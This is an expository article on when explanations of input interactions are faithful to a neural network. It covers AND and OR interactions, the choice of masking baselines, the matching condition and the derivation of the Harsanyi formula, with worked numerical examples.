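# When an Explanation of Interactions Among Inputs Is Faithful to a Neural Network

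## Interactions among inputs and what a faithful explanation claims

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as the probability that a film review is favourable. Large networks have billions of parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them why a particular input led to a particular output. Researchers therefore often alter the input, record how the output changes, and summarize the results in an explanation. The most common kind gives each part of the input a number, called its attribution, for its share of the output. An interaction explanation also gives numbers to groups of parts, for effects that the parts have only in combination. Either kind is faithful if it reflects what the network does. Researchers have formalized this requirement in several ways, and an explanation can satisfy one formal condition but fail another.

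### Why scores for single words fall short

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, illustrate the problem with the sentence "sit down and take it easy". The words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", and a network that classifies sentiment may react to the three together in a way that it doesn't react to any of them separately. If so, masking (blanking out) any one of the three removes the whole effect. Scoring each word by how far the output falls when that word is masked therefore credits the full effect to all three words, counting it three times. Scoring each word by what it adds to an otherwise blank sentence misses the effect entirely. Both sets of scores are calculated correctly, but neither shows that the effect belongs to the phrase.

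*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a paper on finding interactions in long inputs, gives an example from a working sentiment classifier. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words one at a time gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails". Masking "never" alone turned the classifier's score from positive to negative, and the SPEX algorithm assigned the effect to the two words as a pair. Someone who read only the single-word scores might instead conclude that the network treats "fails" as praise.

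*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) points out that interactions allow a network to represent the hierarchical structure of language and music, and that popular attribution methods mostly ignore them. Interactions can also arise without any grammatical connection between words. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) examined a sentiment network and found interactions inside the phrase "there's little to love", but it also found interactions that occur because the output levels off once it is negative enough. When a review already contains several hostile words, one more adds little, so these words interact even if they are grammatically unrelated. An interaction is therefore a property of the network's output, and a meaningful phrase is only one possible cause of it.

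### Terms and a worked example

An input variable is a unit of the input that the analyst keeps or masks as a whole: a word, a sentence, an image patch, a column of a table. N stands for the set of all n variables. A masked input keeps the variables in some set S and puts a stand-in for each of the others. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, give the example "The sequel truly elevated the original": if S holds the first, second, fifth and sixth words, a mask token takes the place of "truly" and "elevated". Li and Zhang write the stand-in as a fixed baseline value for each variable. Since every variable is either present or masked, n variables give 2^n masked inputs, counting the unmasked one. A six-word sentence has 64 of them, and a review of 256 words has about 10^77. (Notation varies here. In *SPEX* the letter S names the variables that the analyst masks, whereas most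 of this literature, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) included, uses it for those that remain.)

The model score v(S) is the single number the network outputs when every input outside S is masked. For a classifier, it is commonly the logit of the class predicted for the unmasked input, where a logit is the raw value that the network later converts into a probability. For generated text, it can be a measure of the probability that the network still assigns to its original answer. The choice of score matters because two words whose effects add up on the logit scale will generally not add up on the probability scale.

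The analyst uses the explanation to build an explanation function g(S), a simpler function that predicts v(S) for each S. An interaction is a numerical effect that the explanation assigns to a set of variables acting jointly, and its order is the number of variables in the set. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) describes a standard measure of an interaction as the additional benefit the variables produce together, beyond what they produce individually or in smaller groups. An additive explanation is an explanation function that has only a constant and one term per variable, with no terms of order two or more.

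The following example illustrates these terms with three variables, a, b and c, and invented numbers. Here v(ab) is the score when a and b remain and c is masked.

| Variables present | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model score v | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Alone, a adds 1 to the score, b adds 1 and c adds nothing, for a total of 2 out of the full score of 6. Removing one variable at a time from the complete input lowers the score by 5 for a, 5 for b and 2 for c, for a total of 12. The two measurements differ for every variable, so no single number per variable can match both.

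The second difference isolates what a and b do jointly while c is masked:

v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅) = 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2.

The second difference measures how much the effect of adding a changes when b is present. Adding a raises the score from 0 to 1 when b is masked and from 1 to 4 when b is present, so the second difference is 3 − 1 = 2. Swapping a and b gives the same result. The second difference is zero when the two effects add, positive when the variables reinforce each other, and negative when they overlap. Kang and colleagues found both positive and negative interactions when a vision-language model described a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball. The patches showing the dog and those showing the ball contributed more together than the sum of their separate effects, while different parts of the dog contributed less.

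The joint effect of a and b is 2 only when c is masked. When c is present, the same calculation gives v(abc) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(c) = 6 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 4. So c doubles the joint effect of a and b, even though it has no effect alone or with only one of them. The increase of 2 is a third-order effect. Extending the alternating sum to sets of any size gives the AND interaction, an effect that counts only when all the variables in its set are present.

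### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can be dangerous. In their example, it may be the worst kind a judge could get when she receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning.

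An explanation can also be useful to people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations, distrust the others, and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words played no part in any prediction. They therefore argue that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality or human-made answer keys.

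A plausible interaction explanation is easily mistaken for a faithful one, because a group such as "take it easy" looks right to anyone who speaks English. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, and found that it recovered the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, that agreement supports plausibility. The network might reach the answer from other sentences, and a faithful explanation would then have to differ from the annotations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a check must be able to refute the explanation, and cites earlier findings that some methods produce the same explanation even after the network's weights are randomised.

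Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Researchers had mostly treated it as all or nothing, and used counter-examples to show that one method after another was unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think such counter-examples will always turn up, because an interpretation only approximates the model's reasoning process, so it loses information and must differ from that process on some inputs. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a region of inputs as small as a single input, and whether that is faithful enough for practical use.

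The argument from lost information applies only partly to interaction explanations. An explanation of the example above can have eight terms, which are enough to reproduce all eight scores exactly. However, it is exact only for the masked versions of one input, and it is as long as the table of scores. Once the analyst drops terms to make it readable, its faithfulness is again a matter of degree.

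### Three different claims

Faithfulness is a form of accuracy, so it can only be judged against a definite claim. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, make this argument about attributions and selected sets of important features. One published criterion tests whether attributions predict how the score changes when the input changes. Another tests whether the selected words alone keep the score up, and a third tests whether removing them lowers it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They attribute the conflict to the fact that the explanations come without a definite claim, so the intended use has to determine what the claim is. Interaction explanations are ambiguous in the same way, and three possible claims are easily confused.

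The weakest claim is that the explanation's terms add up to the model's score on the unmasked input, a property called efficiency in game theory. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of formal definitions, lists a closely related property called local accuracy, which means that the explanation and the model agree at the input being explained. In the running example, an additive explanation with a constant of 0 might give 3 to a, 3 to b and 0 to c. These terms sum to 6, which is the model's score on the unmasked input.

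| Variables present | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model score v | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Explanation function g | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

On the input that keeps a and b, the explanation function gives 6 where the network gives 4, and it is also wrong by 2 on four other masked inputs. Checking the sum is a weak test because it uses only one of the eight scores. An explanation that gave all 6 points to c, which contributes nothing by itself, would also pass.

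A stronger claim is that the explanation predicts the score on every masked input, so that g(S) = v(S) for all 2^n sets S. Li and Zhang define faithfulness as this matching condition. For explanations that can produce an output, Subhash and colleagues define faithfulness as the sum of discrepancies between model and explanation over a chosen set of inputs. Zero error means that the terms add up (efficiency) if the set contains only the unmasked input, and that the matching condition holds if it contains all 2^n masked inputs.

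No additive explanation can match the network in this example. The second difference of an additive function is always zero, because the constant and the two single terms cancel. The network's second difference for a and b is 2, so the absolute errors on the four masked inputs used to compute it must sum to at least 2, and at least one of them must be 0.5 or larger.

How far an explanation falls short of matching is commonly reported as R² over masks, the share of the variance of v(S) that the explanation function accounts for:

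R² = 1 − Σ (v(S) − g(S))² / Σ (v(S) − v̄)²,

where both sums run over all 2^n sets and v̄ is the average score. A perfect match gives 1, and a constant prediction of the average gives 0. In the example v̄ is 1.75 and the lower sum is 31.5. The explanation with 3, 3 and 0 has five errors of 2, so its R² is 1 − 20/31.5, or about 0.37. Giving everything to c yields −2.3, much worse than having no explanation and guessing the average.

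Negative R² values also occur with real networks. Kang and colleagues tested SHAP, a popular method that divides the output among the variables by a rule from game theory and is designed for efficiency. Its R² averaged 0.62 on film reviews of 8 to 15 words, −0.25 on reviews of 32 to 63 words, and −17.31 on the longest reviews, which had over a thousand words. Part of that last figure probably reflects estimation error, since SHAP has to be computed from a sample of masks. The lack of interaction terms cannot be the main cause, because LIME also gives one number per word and still reached 0.59 on the longest reviews. Unlike SHAP, LIME fits those numbers to the scores on masked inputs. SPEX, which includes interactions, reached 0.71. Interactions made a much larger difference on HotpotQA questions with 8 to 15 sentences of context, where LIME reached 0.38 and SPEX reached 0.87.

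Such predictions can cover interventions other than masking, and they can be approximate. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires relevance scores to predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and requires the network to have been trained on inputs altered in the same way. The matching condition is the special case where the interventions are all possible maskings and the tolerance is zero. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models' explanations of their own answers, uses a looser test in which the explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

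The strongest claim is that the explanation describes how the network computes its score. Matching the network's scores on masked inputs does not establish this. One program could look up the example's eight scores in a table. Another could count how many of a and b are present, square the count, and add 2 if all three variables are present. Both programs give the same score for every masked input, so an explanation that assigns a joint effect of 2 to a and b is equally correct for both. Yet no step in the first program corresponds to that effect, and in the second it is a by-product of squaring the count.

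Researchers differ over how much these interactions reveal about a network's computation. Butler and colleagues' method finds which combinations of inputs matter, as a preliminary to studying how the model computes with them. Li and Zhang go further and hold that, once a small set of interactions reproduces the scores, each interaction can count as a symbolic concept that the network encodes. That step needs something like what Jacovi and Goldberg call the Model Assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature relies on this assumption, and they left its merits for others to debate. It is hard to dispute that two models that reason identically will predict identically, but the lookup table and the squaring program cast doubt on the converse, unless "reasoning" means only the pattern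 of inputs and outputs. Definitions based on the network's internals are meant to supply the missing information about how it reasons.

To build an interaction explanation, an analyst must first choose what stands in for a missing variable, because a different choice would change the eight scores. The next steps are to make g match v and then to shorten the explanation, which may have as many terms as there are masked inputs. If the reader wants one number per variable, the analyst must also divide each interaction, such as the 2 that a and b produce jointly, among its variables. Finally, the analyst decides what to claim from the result and tests that claim against the network.

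## Choosing how inputs are masked

We took the masking for granted when we gave the eight scores for a, b and c. A function of two variables is enough to show how much the interactions depend on how inputs are masked.

Take f = x1·x2 at the input x1 = 1, x2 = 1, and suppose first that masking a variable replaces it with 0. Then f is 1 on the full input and 0 when one or both variables are masked, so the explanation has a single term, a pair interaction of 1.

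If masked variables are set to −1 instead, the score with both masked is (−1)·(−1) = 1, which becomes the constant. Restoring either variable alone gives −1, so each has a single effect of −2. The pair interaction is the second difference, 1 − (−1) − (−1) + 1 = 4. The terms add up to the unmasked score, since 1 − 2 − 2 + 4 = 1.

Each explanation satisfies the matching condition on its own four masked inputs, but x1 alone has no effect in one and lowers the score in the other. For baseline values b1 and b2, the pair interaction is (1 − b1)(1 − b2), which can be any number. With b1 = 2 and b2 = 0 it is −1, and two variables that seemed to reinforce each other now seem to overlap. The size and even the sign of an interaction therefore mean little unless the analyst states how the inputs were masked.

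### What to mask and what to score

Before choosing a stand-in, the analyst decides what counts as one variable. Suppose a and b in the running example are two halves of a hyphenated word, and the analyst masks them only together. This leaves four scores: 0 with everything masked, 4 with only the word unmasked, 0 with only c unmasked, and 6 with both unmasked. The word gets a single effect of 4, which includes the joint effect of 2 between its halves. The interaction between the word and c is 6 − 4 − 0 + 0 = 2, which equals the third-order effect found earlier but is now second-order. Coarser units make the explanation shorter and quicker to compute, but they hide whatever happens inside a unit. Images require some grouping, since a single pixel rarely means anything. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, divided each image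 into an 8-by-8 grid before comparing ways of masking it.

The analyst must also choose the score. In part of their work Ren and colleagues used the log-odds of the true class,

v(S) = log( p / (1 − p) ),

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class on the masked input. To see why effects that add up on this scale need not add up as probabilities, suppose two words each raise the log-odds by 2, from 0 to 2 separately and to 4 together. In log-odds they do not interact. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, and their second difference is −0.28. The negative interaction arises only because a probability cannot exceed 1, which leaves the second word less room. Using the true class has a further consequence when the network makes a mistake: the explanation then concerns an answer that the network did not give. To explain the mistake, the analyst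 should score the predicted class.

### What replaces a masked variable

The simplest way to mask an input is to replace it with a fixed baseline value, such as zero, the dataset average, or a blurred copy of an image patch. For text, the baseline is often a mask token, though only some networks were trained with one.

Masking inputs with fixed values can fail in two ways. Ren and colleagues illustrate both with a network that recognizes a bird's head from its forehead, eyes and beak together. If the analyst only blurs the forehead, part of the combined effect remains, and the explanation wrongly assigns that part to the eyes and beak as a pair. If the analyst blacks out all three regions, the black patches may form a line, and the network reacts to this new shape.

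The analyst can replace masked inputs with values drawn from other examples, rather than with one fixed value, and average the score over many draws. Independent background draws ignore the unmasked inputs, so in a table of job applicants they may combine 30 years of work experience with an age of 19. Conditional draws use only values that are consistent with the unmasked inputs, so an applicant with 30 years of experience would get a plausible age.

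Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, define these options in one notation. Functional ANOVA is a technique from statistics that splits a function into a constant, an effect for each variable, and an effect for each larger set after subtracting those of the smaller sets inside it. Their three versions differ only in the score for a set S of kept variables:

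- baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b), with fixed values b for the rest;
- marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], the average over independent background draws;
- conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average over draws that fit the kept values.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the resulting ANOVA effects at a given input are exactly that input's AND interactions. Their formulas for two normally distributed variables show how each version behaves when inputs are correlated. In the table, both variables have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. It gives the terms for x1·x2 at (1, 1), and the last column gives the pair interaction for the sum x1 + x2.

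| Replacement | Constant | x1 alone | x2 alone | Pair, x1·x2 | Pair, x1 + x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Independent background draws | ρ | −ρ | −ρ | 1 + ρ | 0 |
| Conditional draws | ρ | 0 | 0 | 1 − ρ | −2ρ |

The background values are drawn independently of the unmasked variables, but when both variables are masked, their replacements come from the same example and so are not independent of each other. The average product of the replacements is therefore ρ instead of 0, and this ρ reappears in the pair term. Drawing the two replacements from separate examples would return the interaction to 1.

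Conditional draws can produce an interaction that the function itself lacks. The sum x1 + x2 has no interaction in the ordinary sense, but when x1 = x2 = 1 and the inputs have a correlation ρ of 0.9, conditional draws produce a pair interaction of −1.8. This happens because x1 carries information about x2. With x2 masked, the expected sum is 1 + ρ, so x1 gets credit for part of x2's contribution, and likewise x2 for part of x1's. The two single effects total 2 + 2ρ, but the function's output is only 2, so the pair term is −2ρ to remove the excess. The interaction here reflects redundancy in the data rather than a property of the function.

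Fumagalli and colleagues also tested this with four variables, one of which was noise that the function ignored. At a correlation of 0.9, conditional draws gave the noise variable about as large an effect as the others when each was added alone. For their function, the expected effects work out to about 6.4 for the noise variable and 6.5 for each of the other three. But removing any one variable from the full input changed little, because the remaining three carried nearly the same information. The baseline version showed neither pattern.

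The choice matters less when the inputs are independent, since Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the conditional and marginal versions then coincide. If the function is also linear in each variable separately, as x1·x2 is, both equal the baseline version with each variable's mean as its baseline value. Neither condition generally holds for neural networks on text or images.

The masking methods also differ in how much computation they need. A fixed baseline needs one run of the network per masked input, whereas averaging over replacement values needs many. Drawing those values conditionally on the unmasked inputs also requires a model of how the inputs depend on one another, and errors in that model become errors in the explanation. Averages can also hide large differences between draws. Requiring the output to hold for every possible replacement would be a stricter condition, which belongs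 with the discussion of sufficiency.

A model's score for a fully masked input may not be neutral, whatever replaces the masked inputs. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". On a scale from −1 to 1, the sentence scored 0.81, but the baseline, with every word masked, scored 0.54. The effects of the words therefore add up to only 0.28, and the rest of the score is the explanation's constant term.

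### Learning the baseline values

Ren and colleagues propose learning the baseline values instead of choosing them by convention. They start with a function that has one interaction, the product w·(x1 − δ1)·(x2 − δ2)·…, with one factor for each variable in the interaction. Setting any x_j to δ_j makes the product zero, so they regard δ_j as the correct value for x_j when it is absent. The explanation has one term if all the baselines are correct, but they prove that it can have up to 2^m terms if m of them are incorrect. The additional terms are of lower order than the original.

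The two-variable example fits this result, since δ is 0 for both variables and setting both baselines incorrectly to −1 turned one term into four. The number of terms increases more when there are more variables. For example, the product of five variables, each equal to 1, gives one fifth-order interaction of 1 when all the baselines are 0, but 32 terms of 1/32 each when they are all 0.5.

Ren and colleagues therefore conclude that the best baseline is the one that yields the simplest explanation. They appeal to Occam's razor, arguing that the explanation with the fewest interactions may capture the essence of how the network reaches its output. Ideally, the procedure would find the baseline values b that minimize the number of interactions whose size exceeds a threshold, summed over many inputs, but counting every interaction takes exponential time. Since incorrect baselines generate extra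 low-order terms, Ren and colleagues penalize low-order effects instead. They measure how much the output changes when one variable joins a small set of others, and adjust b by gradient descent to make those changes small.

The method works well on artificial functions. Ren and colleagues generated 100 functions whose correct baselines were all known to be 0 or 1, and the learned value fell on the right side of 0.5 about 98 percent of the time. On an older set of test functions, it did so 87 to 92 percent of the time. They then masked random parts of 20 handwritten digits from MNIST and 20 small photographs from CIFAR-10, and measured the strength of the interactions that remained or newly appeared, relative to the original image. Learned baselines did best on both sets, with the lowest ratios. On the photographs, the ratio was 0.12 for learned baselines, 0.40 for conditional draws, 0.66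 for zero baselines and 0.80 for average values. On the digits, it was 0.22 for learned baselines and 0.30 for average values.

These image results are weaker evidence than they look. The method trains the baselines to reduce interactions, and the ratio measures how far interactions fell, so a low ratio shows mainly that the training succeeded. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the correct baseline for a real image. On a dataset of personal incomes, they point out that their baselines gave occupation more influence than marital status, which matches everyday experience. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, this match is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

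It is also doubtful in principle that a baseline is correct because it gives a simple explanation. Suppose x1 and x2 are doses of two drugs, and a network computes x1·x2 + x1 + x2. At one unit of each, the natural baseline of no drug gives three terms, 1 for each drug and 1 for the pair. A baseline of −1 for each drug gives only a constant of −1 and a pair interaction of 4, because the function equals (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) − 1. The second explanation is simpler, but it represents an absent drug as a negative dose. Choosing the baseline by simplicity finds a convenient way to factor the function, which matches what absence means only in special cases.

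Seeking simplicity can also give a trivial result, because if the baseline equals the input, masking changes nothing and every interaction vanishes. Summing the penalty over many inputs that share one baseline prevents this, but Ren and colleagues also allow a separate baseline for each input. In one experiment on images altered to fool a network, they started each baseline at the altered image and reported that it moved towards the original. For one network on the digits, the baseline's distance from the original fell from 2.33 to 0.43, but on the photographs it fell only from 1.19 to 1.11. If the procedure computed the penalty on the altered image, the penalty was already zero at the start and cannot explain the movement. If it used the original image, the movement is expected, because a baseline equal to the original has zero penalty. Either way, the experiment lends little support to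 the idea that the learned values represent absence.

Ren and colleagues offer some direct evidence that inputs without information produce few interactions. The average interaction strength was 0.23 in white noise, which presumably contains no objects, against 5.53 in normal images. But the method depends on the converse, that a replacement producing few interactions has removed the information, and the drug example shows that this can be false. Learned baselines are a reasonable choice for someone who wants a short explanation, as long as its shortness isn't taken as proof that the masking was right.

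### Masked inputs outside the training data

A more general objection is that nearly all masking can produce inputs unlike any in the training data, such as a photograph with black squares or an applicant aged 19 with 30 years of experience. Fumagalli and colleagues note that drawing replacement values independently of the kept variables breaks the dependence between the two, so the network is tested on inputs with few or no similar training examples. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an August 2026 report by the company Guide Labs about its own models, raises the same objection to zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks. According to the report, the measured effect then reflects how the network extrapolates rather than the role of the masked word.

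This problem can be serious. For example, if x1 and x2 are equal in every training example, the functions x1·x2 and (x1² + x2²)/2 agree on all the training data, so no amount of such data could distinguish them. At (1, 1) with a baseline of 0, the product has a pair interaction of 1 and no single effects, while the other function has single effects of 0.5 each and no interaction. Whether the explanation of a trained network contains an interaction would then depend on its architecture, its initial weights and other incidental details of training.

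Conditional draws avoid the problem because they produce only inputs from the training distribution. For the same reason, they give these two functions identical explanations at every input from that distribution. An analyst therefore cannot use them to find out what the network would do if a sensor failed and x1 no longer equalled x2.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues have a different aim in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (June 2026). They want to audit what a deployed model uses, as opposed to what a retrained model could learn. Their main result concerns what a single score per pair of inputs cannot express. They replace absent inputs with draws from a background distribution, hold that the choice of background defines the quantity being estimated, and test how sensitive their results are to it. Their focus on the deployed network implies a reply to the objection, because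 the network's response to an unusual combination of inputs is then part of what the analyst set out to measure.

The reply is sound for audits of that kind. A network that computes x1·x2 responds differently to a broken sensor than one that computes (x1² + x2²)/2, and people who rely on the network may need to know that. But the reply does not show that the interaction matters in the network's ordinary predictions, because the two networks give the same output whenever x1 and x2 are equal.

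### Faithful to the network or supported by its training

Guide Labs instead addresses the objection in its definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions. The first, agreement, is the requirement described earlier that the explanation predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance ξ. Formally, |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δ is the observed change in the output and Δ̂ is the predicted change. The second, validity, requires that training either included the altered states or explicitly regularized the network for them.

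The matching condition is a strict form of agreement, but it includes no requirement like validity. In the running example, seven of the eight scores are for masked inputs. If the training data contained no such inputs, an explanation that reproduces all eight scores is faithful under Li and Zhang's definition but not under Guide Labs'.

The company's remedy is to train with masks. Its main model builds on masked diffusion, a kind of training that picks a noise level t between 0 and 1, replaces each token with a mask token with probability t, and has the network restore the originals. If t is uniformly distributed, a sequence of six tokens is equally likely to have any number of them masked, from none to all six. Each particular set of three kept tokens then has a 1 in 140 chance of occurring. For 256 tokens, a training run can include only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^77 masked versions.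 Coverage can therefore only mean that training included this kind of masking, and the network may still respond erratically to some of the masked inputs that an explanation uses.

Training with masks also affects what the interactions mean. A network that learns to predict well from incomplete inputs must use the visible inputs to make up for the missing ones. If the target is x1 + x2 and only x1 = 1 is visible, the prediction that minimizes expected squared error is 1 + ρ, the same as with conditional draws. A well-trained network would therefore show a pair interaction near −2ρ. This interaction is part of the network's behaviour, but it still comes from the correlation in the data.

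The validity condition mostly rules out explanations of a network that someone else has trained without masks. The network can be fine-tuned with masks, but Guide Labs considers the guarantees weaker than those of masking from the start. Fine-tuning also produces a new network, and an explanation of it may not hold for the network in use.

In *Representable but Unlearned*, Khodagholi and Yousefi (2026) instead call an explanation faithful if it describes the fixed predictor it comes from. They distinguish this from the claim that training constrained the dependence the explanation describes, and from the claim that the prediction agrees with a measured effect in the world.

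Khodagholi and Yousefi's main case is siRNA, short double-stranded molecules that can silence a gene. Chemists can modify either strand, and Khodagholi and Yousefi ask whether modifying both does more than the two separate effects would suggest. From laboratory measurements of 165 combinations, they computed 140 interactions, using the same second difference as in the running example. A preprocessing step had blanked 44 columns of chemical features, so the network received only 90 distinct inputs and could not reproduce all the interactions at once. Restoring the columns removed that limit, but retraining reduced the mean squared error of the predicted interactions by only 0.000017, from about 0.068, because the restored features never occurred in the training inputs.

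An analyst could switch on one of those features and record precisely how the output changes. The result would describe the network correctly, even though no training example had influenced how the network uses that feature. Similarly, if a network trained only on inputs where x1 equals x2 happens to compute x1·x2, an interaction of 1 describes the network correctly, although the training data did not determine it.

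Much of the disagreement with Guide Labs is about whether the word "faithful" should include support from training. Treating faithfulness and training support as separate claims seems more useful to anyone explaining an existing network, since interactions on unfamiliar masked inputs can still be reported, as long as they are labeled that way. The choice of masking then depends on the intended use. A bank that wants to know how its credit model treats an incomplete application should use the value that its software inserts into an empty field, even if the training data never contained it. If the bank wants to know which combinations of inputs drive decisions on complete applications, it needs replacements that keep the inputs realistic, and must then allow for interactions that come from correlation between inputs. If no single masking is clearly right, the bank can compute the interactions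 under several and see which keep their sign and rough size.

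## Matching the model on every masked input

Once the analyst has chosen the variables, the score and the masking, the 2^n model scores are fixed numbers that the explanation has to reproduce. Li and Zhang consider a measure of AND interactions faithful if and only if, for every set T of unmasked variables,

v(T) = Σ_{S ⊆ T} I(S),

where I(S) is the effect that the measure assigns to the set S. The right-hand side is the explanation function g(T). An AND effect counts only when all the variables in its set are present, so the sum runs over the sets that fit inside T. One of these is the empty set, whose effect is the constant. In the running example, the score with a and b present must equal I(∅) + I(a) + I(b) + I(ab), and no effect that involves c can contribute.

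The condition is still used under the name universal matching. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* presents the condition as its first theorem, in an equivalent form that writes the constant v(∅) separately from the sum over non-empty sets.

### Solving for the AND interactions

The condition is a system of 2^n linear equations with 2^n unknown effects, and the easiest way to solve it is to start with the smallest sets. When everything is masked, only the constant counts, so I(∅) = v(∅). With a alone present, v(a) = I(∅) + I(a), so I(a) = v(a) − v(∅). With a and b present, subtracting the three effects already known from v(ab) leaves

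I(ab) = v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅),

which is the second difference. With all three present, there are seven known effects to subtract, and the result is

I(abc) = v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(∅).

The sign changes each time the subset loses a variable. For a set S of any size, the formula is

I(S) = Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(L),

where |S| is the number of variables in S.

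Li and Zhang's note prints v(S) where this formula has v(L). With v(S), every interaction of a non-empty set would be zero, because half the signs are positive and half are negative, so the terms cancel. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) prints the correct version.

The formula comes from game theory, where John Harsanyi used it in 1963 to study bargaining among groups of players. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues apply it to networks by treating each input variable as a player and the output as the reward the players earn together.

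In the running example, the constant is 0 and the single effects are I(a) = 1, I(b) = 1 and I(c) = 0. For the pairs, I(ab) = 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, while I(ac) and I(bc) are both 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. The third-order effect is I(abc) = 6 − 4 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 − 0 = 2. Only four of the eight terms differ from zero, and together they reproduce every score:

| Variables present | Non-zero AND effects that count | g | v |
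|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 (a) | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 (b) | 1 | 1 |
| c | none | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 1 (a) + 1 (b) + 2 (ab) | 4 | 4 |
| a, c | 1 (a) | 1 | 1 |
| b, c | 1 (b) | 1 | 1 |
| a, b, c | 1 (a) + 1 (b) + 2 (ab) + 2 (abc) | 6 | 6 |

### Why there is always exactly one solution

Substituting the formula into the condition and counting how often each score appears with each sign proves that the formula works for any number of variables. For T = {a, b}, v(∅) appears once with a plus sign in the constant, once with a minus sign in each of the two single effects, and once with a plus sign in the pair effect, so it cancels. The scores v(a) and v(b) also cancel, leaving only v(ab).

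In general, the score v(L) appears once for every set S that contains L and fits inside T, with the sign (−1)^(|S|−|L|). Suppose T has k variables that L lacks. There are C(k, m) ways to form S by adding m of them to L, where C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from k. The total weight on v(L) is therefore

Σ_{m=0}^{k} C(k, m) (−1)^m = (1 − 1)^k.

This is 0 whenever k is at least 1. The only score with k = 0 is v(T), which has weight 1. The effects inside T therefore sum to v(T), which proves that a solution exists.

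The solution is also unique. Once the effects of all the smaller sets inside T are known, the equation for T has one unknown, I(T), which must equal v(T) minus the sum of those effects. The equation for the empty set determines the constant, which lets us solve for the effects of single inputs, then pairs, and so on up to the full set. Ren and colleagues give the same argument as a proof by induction.

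Li and Zhang also list seven properties of this measure, which they call axioms, as reasons to trust it. One of them, efficiency, is the matching condition for the unmasked input, T = N. Another is that when a variable is added to a set, the larger set's interaction equals the original set's interaction with that variable present minus its interaction with that variable masked. The third-order effect of 2 in the first section was calculated this way. These properties help with calculation and interpretation, but they follow from the matching condition, because that condition determines the formula. They therefore don't provide separate evidence that the explanation is right.

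### The same scores as OR interactions

The AND rule is one way to decide when an effect counts. Li and Zhang illustrate another, the OR rule, with the sentence "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough to make the review negative. Suppose the score is −3 if at least one of these words is present, and 0 otherwise. An AND explanation gives −3 to each word and +3 to the pair. The +3 only prevents counting the same effect twice, but someone might misread it as meaning that the two words together are favourable. An OR interaction counts when at least one variable in its set is present, so a single OR effect of −3 for the pair describes the same scores.

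The matching condition for OR interactions is

v(T) = I_or(∅) + Σ_{S ∩ T ≠ ∅} I_or(S) for every T,

where the sum runs over all sets that share at least one variable with T. Li and Zhang give the solution as I_or(∅) = v(∅) and, for every non-empty set S,

I_or(S) = −Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(N∖L),

where N∖L means all the variables except those in L. The constant needs its own rule, because for the empty set the general formula would give −v(N).

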